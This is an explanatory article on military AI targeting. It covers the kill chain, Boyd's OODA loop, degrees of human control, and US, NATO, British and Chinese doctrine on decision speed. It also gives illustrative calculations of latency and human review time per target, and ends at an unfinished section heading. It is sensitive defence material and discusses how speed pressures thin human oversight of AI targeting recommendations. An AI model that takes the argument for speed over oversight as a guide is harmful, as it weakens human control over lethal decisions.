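# Decision speed and strategic command in military AI

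## What is the sensor-to-shooter timeline, and what is strategic command?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and match weapons to them, and much of its appeal is speed. The usual measure of that speed is the sensor-to-shooter timeline, which is the time between a sensor detecting something and someone using a weapon against it. Strategic command is the direction of the war as a whole by political leaders and senior commanders, who set its aims, grant authority to use force, control escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of the conflict, intended or not) and bring the fighting to an end. A crew may carry out a strike in minutes, but the strike is also an act of policy, and the government has to deal with its consequences. Much of the debate over military AI is about what happens when strikes get faster but strategic command doesn't.

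### The kill chain

Militaries call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The American version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that within the first decades of the 21st century a force would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the planet. The remark became an unofficial slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

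A mobile missile launcher is a heavy truck that can hide in a shed, drive out, fire and drive away. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition that predates the May 2026 revision, sets out who would do what in response to one. Most of these people work in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, particularly in its combat operations division, which handles the current day's fighting.

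Finding a target begins before anyone sees it. Commanders say which kinds of target matter most, and intelligence staff work out where those targets are likely to appear, so that a drone is watching the right valley. When the drone's operators notice a large vehicle leaving a shed, they nominate it only as a possible target, because it may be a fuel tanker.

To fix it, staff turn more sensors on the vehicle, confirm that it is a launcher, and locate it precisely enough to aim at. This can require taking a drone off another task. The combat operations division can often make that decision itself, but sometimes refers it to the air component commander, who is in charge of the campaign's air forces. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay vulnerable. They then track it by keeping sensors on it continuously. If it drives under a bridge and the operators lose it, they have to fix it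 again, and perhaps find it again.

In the target step, the staff decide whether to destroy the launcher or only stop it from firing, and choose an aircraft and a weapon that can reach it in time. They check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians, then get approval from whoever holds the authority. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

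To engage the launcher, a controller confirms that it is hostile and sends the order to the crew, who receive it, understand it and fire. Analysts then point sensors at the site again to assess whether the launcher is out of action and whether the strike served its purpose, and they decide whether to recommend another.

The sensor-to-shooter timeline runs from the find step to the shot. Assessment falls outside it, so a force can shorten the timeline a great deal without learning any sooner whether its strikes are working. The steps overlap in practice. For example, an armed drone that spots a launcher with its own camera may find and fix it at almost the same time.

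"Faster targeting" can mean lower latency or higher throughput. Latency is the time one target takes to pass through the chain, and throughput is the number of targets a force processes in a given period. Throughput can rise while latency stays the same if the force processes more targets at once. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute paper, cites some reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. That average of about one strike every 48 seconds measures throughput, not latency. The paper attributes the scale of the attack to decades of accumulated data.

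### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Preparation is what separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. Staff develop and vet deliberate targets in advance, often days or weeks ahead, and put them into a plan. Dynamic targets turn up too late for that, and the force finds and strikes them during operations. A launcher that has sat in a known depot for a year is a deliberate target; the same launcher on the road at three in the morning is usually a dynamic one. (Usually, because the U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. Given enough time, planners can schedule strikes on most things that move.)

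Deliberate targeting from the air follows the cycle of the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft their missions for a day. Each order normally covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to build, so a headquarters usually works on five at once, from one whose objectives planners are still setting to one whose results analysts are assessing. Dynamic targeting does the same work in much less time, sometimes minutes. The steps stay the same in substance, at least in doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) describes the May revision as reinforcing dynamic targeting as "a process rather than a mission type".

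Exercises suggest that the boundary between deliberate and dynamic targeting does not hold very well. Odom, a retired US Army brigadier general, writes in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that in multiple exercises divisions uniformly abandoned their deliberate plan on the day of execution and struck dynamically. Divisions also do not track damage separately for the two processes, so they cannot know which one produced a result. Exercises are not wars, but this is awkward for anyone who relies on the slower, deliberate process to vet targets.

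### Levels of war and the tasks of strategic command

Military thinkers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. In the scheme that Tollast and colleagues use, tactical work means planning missions in detail and carrying them out. Operational work turns political guidance into plans and allocations of forces. The strategic level lies within government and concerns the purpose of the war.

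Nearly everything in the launcher example so far has been tactical. Deciding how many drones to keep back all month for hunting launchers would be operational. Strategic questions include whether this country's missile forces should be a target at all and, if the launcher might carry a nuclear warhead, whether its owner would take the strike for the start of an attack on all its other launchers.

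Strategic command first has to set the aims, which targeting staff use to work out what effects they are trying to achieve. Then it has to grant authority. According to Tollast and colleagues, Britain uses a Targeting and Effects Directive to define the targets and who can take which decision, while rules of engagement confirm the circumstances in which forces may operate. If a strike puts civilians at risk, someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so.

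Strategic command also has to restrain force. Ministers and senior officials must make some decisions on very sensitive targets themselves. The U.S. Air Force likewise treats a target as sensitive if the likely harm to civilians crosses a national threshold or the strike could have adverse political consequences. Some of these targets may require approval from above the joint force commander.

How to read the opponent is harder to set out in a directive. Leaders have to judge what the other side thinks is happening to it, what it will tolerate, and whether its losses are moving it towards the outcome they want. The decision to stop depends on that judgement and on the assessment of earlier strikes. Success against one set of targets can remove the need to strike similar ones, but someone has to recognise this for those strikes to be called off.

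Governments cannot do all this by approving strikes one at a time, so they delegate. Under mission command, superiors state their intent and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The U.S. Air Force has made this its philosophy of command, partly because it expects opponents to disrupt its communications and cut off people at the front from their superiors. For the launcher, the intent might be to keep missiles off a port until a convoy has sailed, and the people who encounter the launcher would decide how to do that. Mission command still requires strategic thinking, but commanders have to do it earlier. In the same doctrine, the Air Force expects much quicker reactions between sensor and shooter when commanders have made objectives, priorities and intent clear before anyone identifies a target.

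### Boyd's OODA loop

Arguments for deciding faster than an opponent usually go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea. His OODA loop describes a decision as observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with feedback between the steps. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) recounts how Boyd saw that pilots who completed the cycle faster than their adversaries gained a decisive advantage, and how he extended the idea from dogfights to campaigns and strategy over two decades of briefings.

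Boyd recommended a faster tempo, meaning a higher rate of deciding and acting relative to the opponent, because of its effect on the opponent's understanding. Events stop matching the enemy commander's picture of the situation, and confusion spreads from there. The popular version omits this purpose and reduces the lesson to going round the loop faster in order to win.

Orientation is the step in which people work out what their observations mean. In the 1980s the loop was still four words in a cycle, and *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out how much it then resembled the improvement cycles of factory management. Boyd's sketch of 28 June 1995 looks very different, with orientation at the centre and genetic heritage among the things that shape it. Raska adds culture, experience, analysis and learning. Orientation affects what people notice as well as what they decide.

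*Speed versus Quickness*, a post on a website about Boyd's ideas, works through a case in which this beats raw speed. Side B has the faster loops. Side A, however, can follow how B understands the situation, and B cannot do the same to A. A therefore controls the pace and shape of the action, and Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop even though B's cycles are inherently faster. (B may still recover the initiative if A fails to press its advantage.)

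Software that spots the launcher truck sooner speeds up observation. It does not settle whether the crew has come out to fire, to escape or to draw a strike onto a decoy, which is a matter of orientation. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop scales up to the strategic level at all.

### Where the human stands

AI can enter the kill chain as an autonomous weapon or as decision support. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision support system finds, ranks or recommends options for a human who formally decides. The launcher appears on a screen with a label and perhaps a suggested aircraft, and an officer still has to approve the strike. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Burgos-Herrera, speaking for one such project, stresses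 that the tools give a trained targeting officer better data and that the decision is one "that a human should make".

A related set of labels describes when the human acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until an officer approves that particular strike. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead while a supervisor watches, and the supervisor can stop it if they notice a problem in time. A human before the loop decides in advance on the conditions under which a machine may act, such as against any launcher of a certain type, inside a certain area, until midnight. This is called pre-authorisation, and it is much older than AI. For example, people who lay a naval mine make the decision when they lay it, and nobody reviews the individual ship that later sets it off.

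The labels show who could intervene, but not how much thought goes into a decision. An officer in the loop with ten seconds per target may contribute less judgement than one who spent a week drafting the conditions.

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence, managing targets and supporting command. Newsmax explained in April 2026 that it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, the original AI contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir has reportedly become the main contractor. The software combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on troops into one picture. It builds a targeting workflow from an observed threat, compares the available aircraft and weapons, and presents a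 commander with options. Users can also question it in ordinary language. In April 2026 they did so through Anthropic's model Claude, which the Pentagon was preparing to replace after a dispute over the company's limits on its use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. It is decision support by the definitions above, although Tollast and colleagues note that US forces also use it to automate parts of the targeting workflow.

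### The conflict over time

Some of the delay in a kill chain serves no purpose. An analyst scrolling through hours of empty footage, or a clerk retyping coordinates from one system into another, exercises no judgement on a government's behalf, and an enemy launcher may fire while they work. The U.S. Air Force reasonably tells commanders to weigh the risk of striking in haste against the risk of not striking in time.

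Other delays are useful. While a strike waits for approval, a lawyer can query the civilian estimate, a commander can ask whether the launcher still matters, a minister can take a phone call, and the results of yesterday's strikes can come in. The U.S. Air Force warns that compressing the cycle leaves less time for coordination, and it lists friendly fire, harm to civilians and redundant attacks among the risks. It also warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can fall into "blind target servicing", where no strategy guides what they hit. Even at the older pace, assessment may lag behind operations.

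Some checks are meant to slow targeting down. UK Defence Journal reports that Tollast and his co-authors criticise the team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web, an initiative to connect the country's digital military systems, for misunderstanding the purpose of safeguards. They argue that legal and ethical checks cannot speed up a targeting cycle, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

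Both kinds of delay look the same on a timeline. When engineers cut an hour from the kill chain, they may be removing time that somebody spent searching for a file or time that strategic command was using.

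## What do military doctrines say about speed, and what do they reserve for commanders?

The United States, NATO, Britain and China all want AI to make their armed forces faster. They have been much vaguer in public about which judgements commanders keep, and they rarely explain what should happen when speed and judgement conflict. Most of what they have published consists of strategies, memoranda and lists of requirements for industry, rather than doctrine in the strict sense of official guidance on how forces fight, such as the U.S. Air Force's manual on targeting. These documents still matter to commanders because officials use them to decide what to buy and which results to count.

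### Getting inside the opponent's decision cycle

American plans for faster command predate the current generation of AI. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) describes an effort to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services to gain decision advantage, the doctrinal term for making better decisions sooner than an opponent. The department hoped to act "inside an adversary's decision cycle", which is close to the popular version of Boyd's loop. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the purpose as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022).

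The strategy divides command into three functions, which it calls sense, make sense and act. Machines would take data directly from the sensors and combine it. Making sense of the data includes predicting what the adversary intends, which is part of what Boyd meant by orientation. The department expected AI to speed this up too. It discusses people mainly under "act", where it mentions "the human elements of decision-making" but says little about what they are. It gives no figures for how much faster commanders should become and doesn't specify which decisions should speed up.

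To reconcile speed with command, the department proposed "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" that would reach from the strategic level down to the units doing the fighting. A bundle for the missile launcher might allow a regional headquarters to jam the crew's communications, strike the launcher and pass its location to an ally as soon as the crew raised the missile. The headquarters would not have to contact the capital first, because it would already have approval. The department also wants commanders at every level trained in mission command, which similarly reduces the need to refer decisions upward.

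Both arrangements keep the human decision but move it earlier, which creates a problem if circumstances change in the meantime. Suppose ministers approve the bundle on Monday and open ceasefire talks on Thursday. The authority is still in force on Friday, and a raised missile triggers it regardless of how the talks are going. The published summary has no rule for when a bundle should lapse or who must review it. The department tells commanders to train for conditions in which "adversary intentions are ambiguous", which is when Monday's approval is most likely to be out of date.

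### "Speed wins"

A data and AI strategy followed in 2023, and a memorandum of 9 January 2026 made a sharper change. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, commits to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He wants his staff to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

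Most of the passage is about getting AI into service, although out of context this sounds like a theory of combat. Fielding speed is how quickly a new model gets from its developer to the soldiers who use it, while fighting speed is how quickly a force acts on something it has noticed. Hegseth's firmest deadlines concern fielding. New commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and each of seven flagship projects should have a first demonstration within six months. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* recounts that when Hegseth said "Speed wins" in a talk at SpaceX, he was describing what he expected of the office that leads the department's AI work.

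Hegseth's orders also concern the speed of fighting. He requires "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for the flagship projects. Deployment velocity is plainly about fielding. He doesn't define operational cycle time, which might be the time a headquarters takes to get from a detection to a strike, or the time a project team takes to try out a tool in the field and improve it. One of the projects, Agent Network, covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also wants software updates to reach operators faster than the enemy can adapt, and in that case fielding speed and fighting speed are more or less the same thing.

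"Imperfect alignment" is also ambiguous. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, and on that reading Hegseth is willing to field systems that sometimes pursue something else. Officials use it to mean getting offices and policies to agree with one another. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "align" only in the officials' sense, for example when he directs that existing AI guidance should align with his instructions, so there is some support for that reading. On either reading, he ranks one risk above another without estimating the size of either, and he doesn't say whether the ranking holds for every kind of decision.

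The argument for speed is more plausible for fielding AI than for using it in combat. If a new planning tool is clumsy, users can complain and developers can fix it within the month, whereas a rival who gets years ahead may be hard to catch. A mistaken strike can't be undone, and if the opponent takes it for the start of a larger attack, the damage may go well beyond the target.

Fast fielding still affects commanders, because they learn from testing when to distrust their software. Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, as well as in contracting and hiring. In 2025 he had already cut the Pentagon's operational test office by more than half, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and its staffing has only partly recovered.

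The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published some evidence on the state of these checks on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them tools for identifying targets, about the six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common such gaps are. The division that helps teach the tenets was understaffed, with three of its ten authorized posts filled by February.

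The unclassified memorandum contains no passage on human judgement in the use of force. The limits Hegseth recognises in it are legal. Contracts must let the department put AI to "any lawful use", and the board can't waive a statute. The rules on autonomous weapons are in a separate directive, DoD Directive 3000.09, and the memorandum has a classified annex, so the omission doesn't show that commanders have lost their role. But it does affect what the department's leaders will see. They will get monthly reports on speed, and Hegseth also asks for measures of usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could measure whether decisions have improved, if someone defines it that way.

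Time saved is easier to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the two officials who receive those monthly reports, has described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. That fortyfold saving is probably real, but it does not show whether the department makes better decisions about strikes.

### Options within seconds

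Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026, concerns the speed of fighting. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on the Palantir work that underpins Maven.

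The department is much more explicit here about the role of people than Hegseth was in January. It states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, adds that human judgement stays "at the center of every targeting decision". These statements are consistent with the memorandum, since Hegseth was mostly writing about how fast to field AI and Stanley is describing who decides once it is in use.

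The department has given a rough time for the machine's part of the work but none for the commander's. If the agents produce an option every ten seconds and a commander spends two minutes on each, twelve more arrive while the commander considers the first. The headquarters can let the queue grow, ignore most of it, bring in more officers or give each option less thought, and the commander remains formally in charge in every case. The department does not say which it would prefer. It also does not say whether the agents ever propose waiting, which is sometimes the best option but which a search for targets would not naturally turn up.

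At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary published by War on the Rocks the same year, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should therefore redesign that oversight. The argument rests on a difference between AI and most earlier weapons technology, such as guided missiles, which carry out a decision that somebody has already made. Militaries built their checks around the pace of that person. Software that ranks targets does part of the deciding, and people may not have time to question the result.

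If this is right, commanders can't have options in seconds and also keep the control they had over every decision. The commentary recommends that allied governments agree, before they finish integrating the systems, which judgements should stay human.

### NATO's principles

NATO would be an obvious place to reach such an agreement, but its AI strategy hardly addresses the question. NATO (2024) released the revised strategy on 10 July 2024, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported at the time that only a summary was public. The allies consider it vital to use generative AI and similar technologies "as soon as possible", where applicable, which again concerns the speed of fielding. The published text doesn't cover how quickly a commander should decide or which decisions should be reserved for commanders.

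NATO wants "measurable steps" to integrate AI into the forces that members commit to the alliance, along with a trained workforce and a network of test centres. It protects human judgement indirectly, through six principles of responsible use that the allies endorsed in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Some of these would slow a targeting staff down if strictly enforced. For example, an officer would need time to trace why the software put a building at the top of the target list.

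The allies don't say how much time is required, or who may waive it in an emergency. They list accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that merit more attention. They come closest to weighing speed against care when they say NATO should "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner". The drafters evidently wanted both, but the sentence doesn't help an officer who has to choose between them. The wording may commit governments to so little because all thirty-two had to accept it.

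Vagueness about what a person must check before a strike causes practical problems in a coalition. One ally's software may find a target that another ally's aircraft will strike, and the two allies may disagree about those checks. If the data moves between them in seconds, they will have only seconds to discover the disagreement.

### Britain's "deciders"

That could happen in the Digital Targeting Web, a system Britain is building and wants to use to pass targeting data directly to allied weapons. When John Healey announced it as defence secretary, he promised the forces the ability to act "at speeds never seen before", UK Defence Journal reported. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which lists problems for industry to solve, says in its introduction that British forces must "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster" than their adversaries.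 The inclusion of assessment is welcome, since the sensor-to-shooter timeline leaves it out.

The ministry also asks for a chain of sensors, deciders and weapons that it can replicate across tactical, operational and strategic headquarters. This makes sense for moving data, since all three need a current picture, but it's less clear that it makes sense for making decisions. A strategic headquarters may be deciding whether to fight a country at all, and receiving the coordinates of that country's tanks sooner doesn't improve the decision. This is a practical concern for Britain because a minister has confirmed that ballistic missile warning will form part of the web, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK to link missile warning into digital targeting network*.

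The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) describes the web as decision support for human operators. In its example, a warship detects enemy drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat and order a nearby jet to shoot the drones down. British policy on military AI requires "meaningful human control", which includes human responsibility and accountability.

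The ministry's own wording is less clear. Under the heading of human-machine teaming, the ministry requires that people stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the machine takes the decisions. The ministry presumably meant that the AI should augment and the humans decide, because in the scenario below it, human operators validate the AI's output and check it against the rules of engagement. The error is unfortunate because the document is for the companies that will write the software.

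One of the ministry's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". Under it, designers should plan for operations at machine speed and earn confidence through explainable outputs, records that nobody can alter and "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into software so that the system applies them automatically. Some of a commander's restrictions would work well as code. For example, a program can consistently refuse any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital. But it is much harder to write a rule in advance for whether a lawful strike is still worth its diplomatic cost.

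The ministry recognises that speed and judgement can conflict. It asks industry how decision support can "increase the pace of decision making whilst maintaining the integrity". Suppliers can build a good audit trail, but ministers and commanders have to decide how much speed to give up for a second opinion. In one of the ministry's scenarios, British officers coordinate NATO targeting while an adversary gathers forces near a border, and they have to limit "the risk of miscalculation". The requirements attached to that scenario cover the rapid flow of data, NATO standards and interoperability, but not miscalculation.

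Britain also hasn't settled what would count as success. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* reports that officials have told industry they want more targeting "scale, pace and precision by 2030", but finds that the initiative has neither an end state nor discrete outcomes. Scale, pace and precision can conflict, since a headquarters that handles more targets in less time may check each one less carefully, and officials haven't said which should take priority. RUSI also finds that the early work concentrates on deliberate targeting. Time saved there could go into more vetting or more targets.

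Some talk of machine speed is about moving data. UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* quotes Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, a senior officer in the command responsible for the Digital Targeting Web, who wants information to move "at machine speed" between networks with different levels of classification. This would save staff a lot of retyping without necessarily making anyone decide faster. The web's effect on commanders will only become clear with use. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that work towards the 2027 target was progressing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), and an air vice-marshal told Janes in March to expect an "incremental uplift" by the end of 2026.

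### China's "intelligentised" warfare

As of mid-2024, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentised" warfare, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The term means roughly the use of AI throughout the armed forces, which is the third phase of China's military modernisation, after mechanisation and the adoption of information technology. Outsiders comparing Chinese thinking with the texts above therefore have to infer it from speeches, newspaper commentaries and journal articles by people who may or may not have influence.

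Chinese writers, like their American counterparts, expect AI to shorten the OODA loop. Some imagine war becoming a contest between algorithms, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*. Chinese writers pay at least as much attention to slowing the opponent. PLA theorists treat the networks that connect an enemy's sensors, headquarters and weapons as the main target, and a commentary in War on the Rocks describes how they would use AI to find the weak points and paralyse the whole system. Tempo is relative, so a force can gain as much by depriving the enemy's headquarters of information as by speeding up its own. This approach is closer to Boyd's original idea than a focus on the speed of one's own kill chain.

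Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, finds the PLA "relatively pragmatic" about human judgement compared with the American and NATO discussion. Its thinkers look for whichever mix of human and machine brings an operational advantage, and they don't treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. They still see a role for people. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, explains that participants in the PLA debate assume "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses. Liu Guozhi, who then directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted in 2016 that a composite of human and machine would be the highest form of intelligence.

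The PLA also has its own reasons to want help with decisions. Since 2015 its leaders have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Leaders who doubt their officers' judgement see less risk in giving a machine a share in decisions. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025) describes AI wargaming and planning tools as the PLA's substitute for combat experience.

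Chinese theorists may also hope to keep more decisions at the top. They believe that AI will greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making, according to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. The Americans proposed to avoid delay by delegating authority in advance, but a headquarters with fast enough software might need to delegate less. Kania writes that the PLA stresses unified command at the strategic level but has also been training front-line officers to use what it calls "subjective initiative", and she thinks its regional commands are trying to balance the two. AI could strengthen either approach, because the data feed that lets a junior officer act alone also lets a general in Beijing watch and interfere.

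Chinese scholars worry about control more than this enthusiasm would suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Several scholars doubt that people can fully control or predict these systems, and some warn that losing control could escalate a war. Others worry about overreliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The scholars also point out that current AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from civilians. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think emerging technologies could make pre-emptive strikes more common and escalation harder to control.

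The Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed mostly favour building the systems anyway, because they see AI as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent. At least one urges caution in applying it, but Bresnick reports no agreed rule for when a commander should slow down or overrule the software. The articles are limited as evidence because only 20 of the 59 came from authors with PLA affiliations, censorship may have removed some criticism, and all predate DeepSeek and the recent Chinese work on military language models. Kania finds that PLA researchers are now proposing command systems that use several AI agents, which sound much like Agent Network.

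The scholars' doubts about data are harder to dismiss as outdated. Because of its long peace, China has few combat records to train AI on, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war. Some of the scholars think it may be impossible to give AI weapons combat experience through data. If the same is true of software for commanders, the PLA can't use it to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience.

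## How much time does AI save, and at which step?

When officials say that AI has made targeting faster, they may mean lower latency, higher throughput or a smaller staff doing the same work. A headquarters that plans faster but has no spare aircraft will not strike more targets. If it halves its staff, it may keep up the same pace with half as much human attention on each target.

Each of these changes also affects commanders differently. Lower latency leaves a minister less time to stop a particular strike. Higher throughput gives the minister more strikes to track, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

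### A worked example of latency

If a target passes through the steps one after another, its latency is the sum of the time each step takes:

latency = identification + planning + authorisation + weapon delivery

Suppose identification takes 60 minutes, planning 20, authorisation 10 and weapon delivery 30. Then suppose AI cuts identification and planning to one minute each and changes nothing else. These numbers are made up for illustration.

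| Step | Minutes before | Share of total | Minutes after | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 60 | 50% | 1 | 2% |
| Planning | 20 | 17% | 1 | 2% |
| Authorisation | 10 | 8% | 10 | 24% |
| Weapon delivery | 30 | 25% | 30 | 71% |
| Total | 120 | | 42 | |

Identification and planning together are now 40 times faster, but the whole chain is a little less than three times faster. Better software would hardly shorten it further, because the total would still be 40 minutes even if both steps took no time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that you can't speed up limits how much you gain from speeding up the rest.

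Getting below 40 minutes requires shortening weapon delivery or authorisation. Delivery time depends on how far away the weapon is and how fast it flies. A commander can shorten it by keeping armed aircraft near the likely targets, but that takes more fuel and crews. Shortening authorisation seems to need no extra resources. The officer still takes ten minutes, but that is now 24% of the total instead of 8%, and authorisation is by far the longest step inside the headquarters. This makes it the obvious step to shorten next, and halving it would cut the remaining time by about an eighth.

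Some of the 78 minutes that AI removed may also have been useful delay, because a minister could still have called off the strike in that time.

In real kill chains, steps overlap, so the true latency can be shorter than the sum. Part of the authorisation time may be a request waiting in an inbox, and software can remove that wait without reducing the time anyone spends thinking. Rejected plans add time. If the officer rejects one plan in five, each approved plan takes an average of 12.5 minutes of authorisation instead of 10. The machine needs only a minute to write a replacement, so nearly all the extra time is spent by the officer on checking.

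### How much attention each target gets

Agent Network could create a queue of targets waiting for an officer's approval, which would add to the latency of every target in the queue.

The review load, which is the human time available for each target, shows how little time the officers might have. If a targeting cell has 20 people on duty at every hour of the day, they have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 person-minutes a day between them. That is 28.8 person-minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, or 5.8 at 5,000.

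This estimate is also illustrative, and it overstates the time available for each target because it assumes that all 20 people do nothing but review targets. Keeping 20 desks filled around the clock would take 40 people on twelve-hour shifts. If the rules require two people to review every target, each would have less than three minutes per target at the higher rate.

The cell could divide its time unevenly. At 5,000 targets a day, it could spend one minute on each of 4,500 routine targets and still have almost 49 minutes for each of the other 500. This would be sensible if staff could always tell which targets were routine before looking closely, but they can't. For example, US databases still listed a school in the Iranian town of Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility when US forces struck it on 28 February 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led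 to the Minab school strike* (2026).

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the best-known claim about staff size, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

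The comparison holds performance equal, so the hundredfold saving is in people. It doesn't mean the corps found or struck anything a hundred times faster.

Probasco and her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system. The team did not time the two cells on the same task. Probasco also doesn't define the "performance" that the corps matched, because she was studying how the Army developed the software and deliberately left out operational details. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

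It's also unclear whether the two headcounts cover the same jobs. The 20 are the people in the targeting cell, not the engineers at the software and AI companies, at least 21 of them, that helped develop the system. The 2,000 are staff members whose work the 2003 cell benefited from, which may be a wider group. The saving is probably still large, but the ratio of 100 to one isn't a measurement of it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's paper, nevertheless wrote without qualification in 2026 that the corps accomplished with 20 people what "had required a team of 2,000".

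Without Maven, according to Probasco, staff collect the data by hand, process it, ask for permission, match a weapon to the target and pass the permission on, and they can make mistakes at each step. Maven saves some of this work by highlighting images for analysts to review and carrying their request to the person who decides, then to the unit that fires. Many of the 2,000 people were presumably moving information around, but others may have been checking it, and the comparison doesn't show how many.

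Some evidence suggests that people need to check Maven's identifications. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite evaluations by the same corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures date from 2024, and the software has changed a lot since then, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed. Until it does, some of the time Maven saves at identification may have to be spent on review.

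Army leaders hope to go much further. Probasco describes a vision of making 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that rate, the 20-person cell from the calculation above would have 72 person-seconds for each decision. The corps has not shown that it can do this.

### The planning experiments at Nellis

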